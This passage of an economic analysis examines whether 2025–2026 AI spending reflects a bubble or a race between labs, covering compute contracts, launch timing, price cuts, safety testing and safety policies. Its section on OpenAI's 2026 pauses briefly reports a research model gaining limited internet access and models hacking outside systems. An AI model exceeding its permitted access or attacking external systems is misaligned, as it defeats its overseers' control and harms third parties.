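| Further estimated computing payments, outside the total | 150–175 |

Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes over the next twelve months, not counting salaries. But it took in more that quarter than in the whole first half of 2026, so its revenue could plausibly grow enough to cover these commitments. The danger, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, is that its customers can leave at any time.

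In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if he bought enough computing to support $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Its contracts with Google and Amazon, however, require minimum payments even if it uses less computing than planned. These payments could keep a race going for a while after demand weakens. If an open model took some of Anthropic's customers, the company would still have to pay for the idle chips, and using them for research would cost little extra.

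### Whether the spending is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay much more for an asset than its future profits can justify, often because they expect the price to keep rising. Companies can then raise money to build more than their customers will pay for, though what they build may eventually be useful. The finance blogger Dubach (2026) notes in *AI Capex Arms Race* that only 5% of installed fiber-optic capacity was in use by 2001. The builders had relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. The cables did fill up, but it took a decade, and dozens of companies went bankrupt in the meantime.

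In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for AI companies, and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. Some economists doubt that AI will earn enough to repay the investment. Dubach cites Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total output by only 1.1–1.6% over ten years, though Acemoglu made it before reasoning models and agents were widely used. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs found that only 12.6% of people used AI daily, up two percentage points from a year earlier, and that only 2% of companies had put a figure on AI's contribution to their profits (华尔街见闻's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！* (2026)).

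The usual reply is that demand exceeds capacity. In June 2026, the head of TSMC said his company would be unable to meet demand for years, and Microsoft was still short of computing power in October. Revenue has also beaten the skeptics' estimates. In March 2026, Dubach thought direct AI revenue across all companies might reach $80–120 billion that year. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were bringing in revenue at a combined rate of about $118 billion a year.

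The demand looks less secure given who the customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 40% of the $2.5 trillion in future revenue that Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have under contract. Both labs lose money and depend partly on investors and suppliers to pay their bills. There are also signs that the chip shortage is easing. The Information reported on unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in a piece published alongside its *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

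The revenue figures are strong evidence that demand for AI is real. But companies are planning for several more years of extraordinary growth, so they could still be building too much. Even if capacity is short in 2026, there could be a glut in 2028.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors became much more worried about AI spending in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked this to midterm votes for limits on data centers. *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 4% again on 25 November.

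On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% and Oracle's reached their lowest price in more than three years. Xinhua cited reports that OpenAI's revenue had stayed at an annual rate of about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target, after a muted response to its GPT-6.2 model. But Nvidia had also delayed its quarterly report because of weaknesses in its financial controls, and the American economy had unexpectedly lost jobs in November.

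Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record that day, according to 每经网's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). If investors had concluded that customers were losing interest in AI, those shares should have fallen too. Their rise fits better with OpenAI losing ground to another closed lab, though one day's prices are weak evidence.

The next round of spending guidance, in early 2027, will be more informative. If companies cut their plans while their customers keep using more AI, that would suggest that easy money had been supporting the spending. If they keep building despite worse terms from lenders, strong demand or racing would be a more likely explanation.

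### Why a bubble and a race look alike

In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible, yet Meta kept building. Dubach argues that this can be rational because, if most of the profits will go to a few winners, a company that slows down is betting that its competitors have overestimated AI.

An outsider would struggle to tell the two apart. Suppose a company can build a data center now for $50 billion and thinks there is a 30% chance that demand for AI will become enormous. If that happens and the company has no rivals, waiting would only delay its sales, which would cost it $100 billion. If it has rivals, waiting would lose it customers for good, which would cost it $200 billion.

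- Without rivals, the expected cost of waiting is 30% × $100 billion = $30 billion, so the company waits.
- With rivals, it is 30% × $200 billion = $60 billion, so the company builds, even though it thinks the data center will probably be a waste. This is racing.
- Suppose instead that the company has no rivals, but excited investors persuade it that the chance is 60%. The expected cost of waiting is 60% × $100 billion = $60 billion, so it builds. This is a bubble.

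The accounts show the same $50 billion in the last two cases. If demand disappoints, the data center is equally empty in both, so a crash would not rule out racing. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what the managers believed about demand and what they thought they would lose by waiting.

Racing and investor optimism can reinforce each other. When labs race for chips, suppliers' sales and share prices rise, which makes investors more optimistic and gives the labs more money to race with.

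### Tax breaks and dearer equipment

In July 2025, the United States changed its tax law to let companies deduct the full cost of servers and similar equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Under the old rules, they could deduct 40% immediately in 2025, less in 2026 and nothing in 2027, and spread the rest over several years. The law covers equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released R1. Any rise in purchases after R1 could therefore partly reflect the tax break, although companies could not be sure in January that Congress would pass it.

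The law has little effect on costs. On $1 billion of servers bought in 2025, a company paying the 21% federal rate would save $210 million in tax in the first year instead of about $109 million, but it would give up deductions in later years. At a discount rate of 8%, getting the money earlier is worth about $16 million, or 1.6% of the servers' price. The law helps companies that are short of cash, but it can't explain why the four largest spenders plan to increase their capex by about 78% in 2026.

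Equipment prices could matter much more. To find out how much computing a company has bought, one has to deflate its spending, meaning divide it by the price of a unit of computing:

growth in computing = growth in spending ÷ growth in price per unit of computing

TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion in 2026 to about $920 billion in 2027, a factor of 1.92, EconoTimes reports. TrendForce expects server shipments to rise by a factor of only 1.36. That implies the average server price will rise by a factor of about 1.41 (1.92 ÷ 1.36), partly because memory is scarce.

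New servers are also faster, so a higher price per server doesn't necessarily mean a higher price per unit of computing. If a new server does 50% more work than last year's, the price per unit falls by about 6% (1.41 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.94), and the computing bought grows by a factor of 1.92 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 2.04. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about speed.

| Gain in work per server | Price per unit of computing | Computing bought |
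|---|---|---|
| None | +41% | +36% |
| 20% | +18% | +63% |
| 50% | −6% | +104% |
| 100% | −29% | +172% |

Spending rises 92% in every row. Without a good estimate of how much faster the servers are, it is unclear whether computing grew more or less than spending. The effect of prices also differs between sellers. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, mainly because it sold more of them.

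Racing can also contribute to higher equipment prices. If several labs and cloud companies rush to buy the same scarce memory at the same time, they push up its price.

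## Release dates, prices and testing time as more direct signs of racing

Capital spending can rise because memory is scarce or borrowing is easy, even if nobody develops AI any faster. Launch dates, safety testing and pauses in training are more direct signs of racing, but the cause of each still has to be established. When a rival did affect them, it was more often a closed lab than an open one.

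### OpenAI's launches after R1

On 27 January 2025, the day chip shares sold off, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Heads of leading labs rarely say so plainly that an open model would make their lab move faster.

OpenAI launched its small reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, and Mercer and colleagues described the launch as a response to DeepSeek. But Altman had written on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks, which it did. The full o3 model, which OpenAI had said in December would follow shortly after o3-mini, did not come out until April. R1 may have brought other products forward, but neither of the two launches with a public schedule came early.

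### Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash around the same time. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs hold back trained models and release them when a competitor advances, but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

Anthropic could not have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 could have affected only its launch date. Competition with a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, explains that date at least as well. Sol ranked above K3 on the leaderboard that Opus 5 then topped.

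Government policy also affected launches that summer. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June order encouraged developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release. If Anthropic did this with Opus 5, the model was ready about three weeks before K3 appeared. The Center for American Progress reported that the administration also used export controls in June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. Anthropic's launch schedule for the rest of the summer may have depended more on government policy than on competition from Moonshot.

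### A median gap of one week

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* covers more releases, with 30 frontier models entering its sample between early 2024 and May 2026. Eight came from Anthropic, which had the most revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. The median Anthropic model came out one week after a rival's frontier release.

Some of this could be coincidence. The other 22 releases came about once every 5.3 weeks. If they were randomly timed, a lab that ignored them would launch a median of about 3.7 weeks after the latest one (5.3 × ln 2). One week is noticeably shorter, but the comparison depends on which rivals count. Models comparable to a leading one appeared more than once every two weeks, and with that larger group, a one-week gap would be close to what chance would produce. Eight releases are too few to tell whether the timing was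 coincidence.

The one-week figure counts open and closed rivals together. Most of the frontier rivals were probably closed, because the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by 0.76 standard deviations of capability at the start of the sample and 0.39 at the end.

### How a release race works

The same paper includes a model of when labs launch. A lab's research keeps advancing while the product it sells stays the same. Each launch has a fixed cost, which covers evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve customers. A small improvement attracts few customers, so the lab waits. Eventually a further improvement would add little to its market share, so waiting longer gains little. The lab therefore launches when the unreleased improvement reaches a threshold, Δ*. If capability grows at a rate g and N similar labs have staggered schedules:

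time between one lab's launches = Δ* ÷ g

time between launches by any lab = Δ* ÷ (N × g)

Suppose each lab launches a model once capability has risen by a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations, and capability grows by 1.03 standard deviations a year, the paper's estimate for the frontier. Each lab then launches about every 15 weeks. If three labs' launches are evenly spaced, each launch comes about five weeks after a rival's, even though no lab is reacting to another.

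In a second version of the model, two equal labs respond to each other, and each month a lab either releases an AI model at the frontier or waits. In the market the paper describes, a lab level with its rivals has 27% of the business. Moving 0.3 standard deviations ahead raises its share to 46%, and falling the same distance behind cuts it to 14%. The table compares the competing labs with a profit-maximizing cartel.

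| Cost of a launch, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Launches per lab per year | Launches under a cartel | Median months after the rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5 |

The calculation produces no stable pattern at costs between 1% and 3%. At other costs, the labs take turns and never launch in the same month. Competition increases the number of launches by 50% at the lowest cost but by only about 15% at a cost of 4%. The model works in whole months, so it cannot explain a one-week gap, but it does show that labs can respond to each other without the closely spaced launches that attract attention.

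In the model, a lab that tests less spends less on each launch and can launch more often. But automating tests also reduces this spending, perhaps without making the tests worse, so frequent launches alone don't show that a lab has become careless.

### Price cuts

Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February 2025 that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days. OpenAI priced o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 93% below o1 and about twice R1's prices. It also gave free ChatGPT users access to the model. R1 is the most likely reason for at least some of these changes, since it had just made reasoning models cheap to use.

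Most list prices barely changed in the weeks after R1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, and its price never changed. The model lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic launching its successor in late February. DeepSeek also raised a price in August 2026, when it ended the promotional rate on V4 Flash, by then a heavily used model.

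Moonshot's Kimi K3 put less pressure on prices than R1 had. According to Taboga, running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with xAI's slightly less capable Grok 4.5. In July 2026, labs were therefore more at risk of being undercut by xAI, whose models are closed, than by Moonshot.

Price cuts are also weaker evidence of racing than launch dates are. Cutting the price of an existing model doesn't make the next one arrive sooner, and it may leave the lab with less money for research.

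### Time for safety testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Some testers of o3 got less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

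R1 was probably not the original cause of rushed safety testing, because OpenAI had already hurried a launch in 2024. In July of that year, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference and two months before Llama 3.1. That timing fits competition with Google, a closed rival, much better than competition with an open one.

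In one case, competition from open models may even have led to more testing. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, later released as GPT-OSS, to run additional safety tests. Altman explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". A company can correct or withdraw a closed model after launch, so it has less reason to find every problem beforehand.

The 30-day access period in the American government's June 2026 order could protect some testing time if labs treat it as a minimum. Earlier drafts had a 90-day period. A lab that waits loses little to American rivals that also wait, but Washington puts no such pressure on Chinese developers of open models.

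### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some labs' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

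Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the existing risk. Anthropic wrote this before R1, and both exceptions cover closed rivals as well as open ones.

An open model would nevertheless make the strongest case for using such a clause. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights, so a closed lab could plausibly argue that its own restraint no longer prevented much harm. But one lab's exception could trigger another's. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a lab can lower its standards a long way and still be more protective than a careless competitor.

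Both companies have since revised their rules. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. By November it had introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and required a review before staff could use a research model and another before its release. The 2025 clause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI thought about competition soon after R1 than of what it would do now.

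### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Neither pause interrupted OpenAI's expansion. It leased about eight gigawatts of capacity in Ohio at around the same time, and in late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also kept launching products, presenting a new personal assistant and other tools at its developer conference on 29 September, nine days into the second pause. Someone who followed only its commitments or its launches would not have known that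 it had stopped training its strongest models.

The pauses show that OpenAI could briefly put care ahead of speed, but not that it had stopped racing. Without competitors, it might have paused for longer or acted before anything went wrong. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If fear of a competitor contributed to this, the competitor was more likely Anthropic than an open developer, since Anthropic was the rival that executives compared OpenAI with in internal messages. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would ease one source of pressure.

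### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. Gan describes the four layers of checks that the one-page document asks each company to set up:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
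- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and sets no penalties. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, but it could lead them to take more care by making it harder for executives to ignore a warning, if auditors and board members are willing to object.

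Most of the signatories' closed-model rivals also signed the accord, so it addresses part of the pressure they put on each other to skimp on safety. It does much less about pressure from DeepSeek or Moonshot, which did not sign. If a company fears losing customers to a Chinese open model, the accord gives it no assurance that the model's developer is taking the same precautions.

### Records that would identify the cause

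The most useful evidence would be each lab's planned launch dates, recorded before a rival's release and compared with the actual dates. Altman's post of 17 January 2025 allows this comparison for o3-mini, but labs rarely announce a date so early. With dozens of such plans, a researcher could compare how far launches moved after open and closed releases of similar quality. If open models were the stronger cause of racing, labs should bring launches forward more after open releases than after closed ones, especially if they were losing customers to open models.

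Public launch dates allow a weaker test of whether Anthropic reacts to rivals. If it does, the time from a rival's release to Anthropic's next one should usually be shorter than the time from an Anthropic release to a rival's next one. If the timing is a coincidence, the two gaps should be about equal on average. However, rivals also react to Anthropic, which could make the gaps equal even in an intense race.

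To tell whether a shorter round of testing was more efficient or just less thorough, researchers would need its dates, the staff and computing time it used, and a list of tests that the lab planned but skipped. Notes from launch decisions could show which competitor managers had in mind when they skipped a test or cut a price.

The American government may already hold some of the best data. If labs submit models before release, the submission dates would show whether Opus 5 was ready before K3 and whether labs hold finished models in reserve. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials and the leading labs met in August 2026 to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The administration has published neither the resulting framework nor any submission dates.
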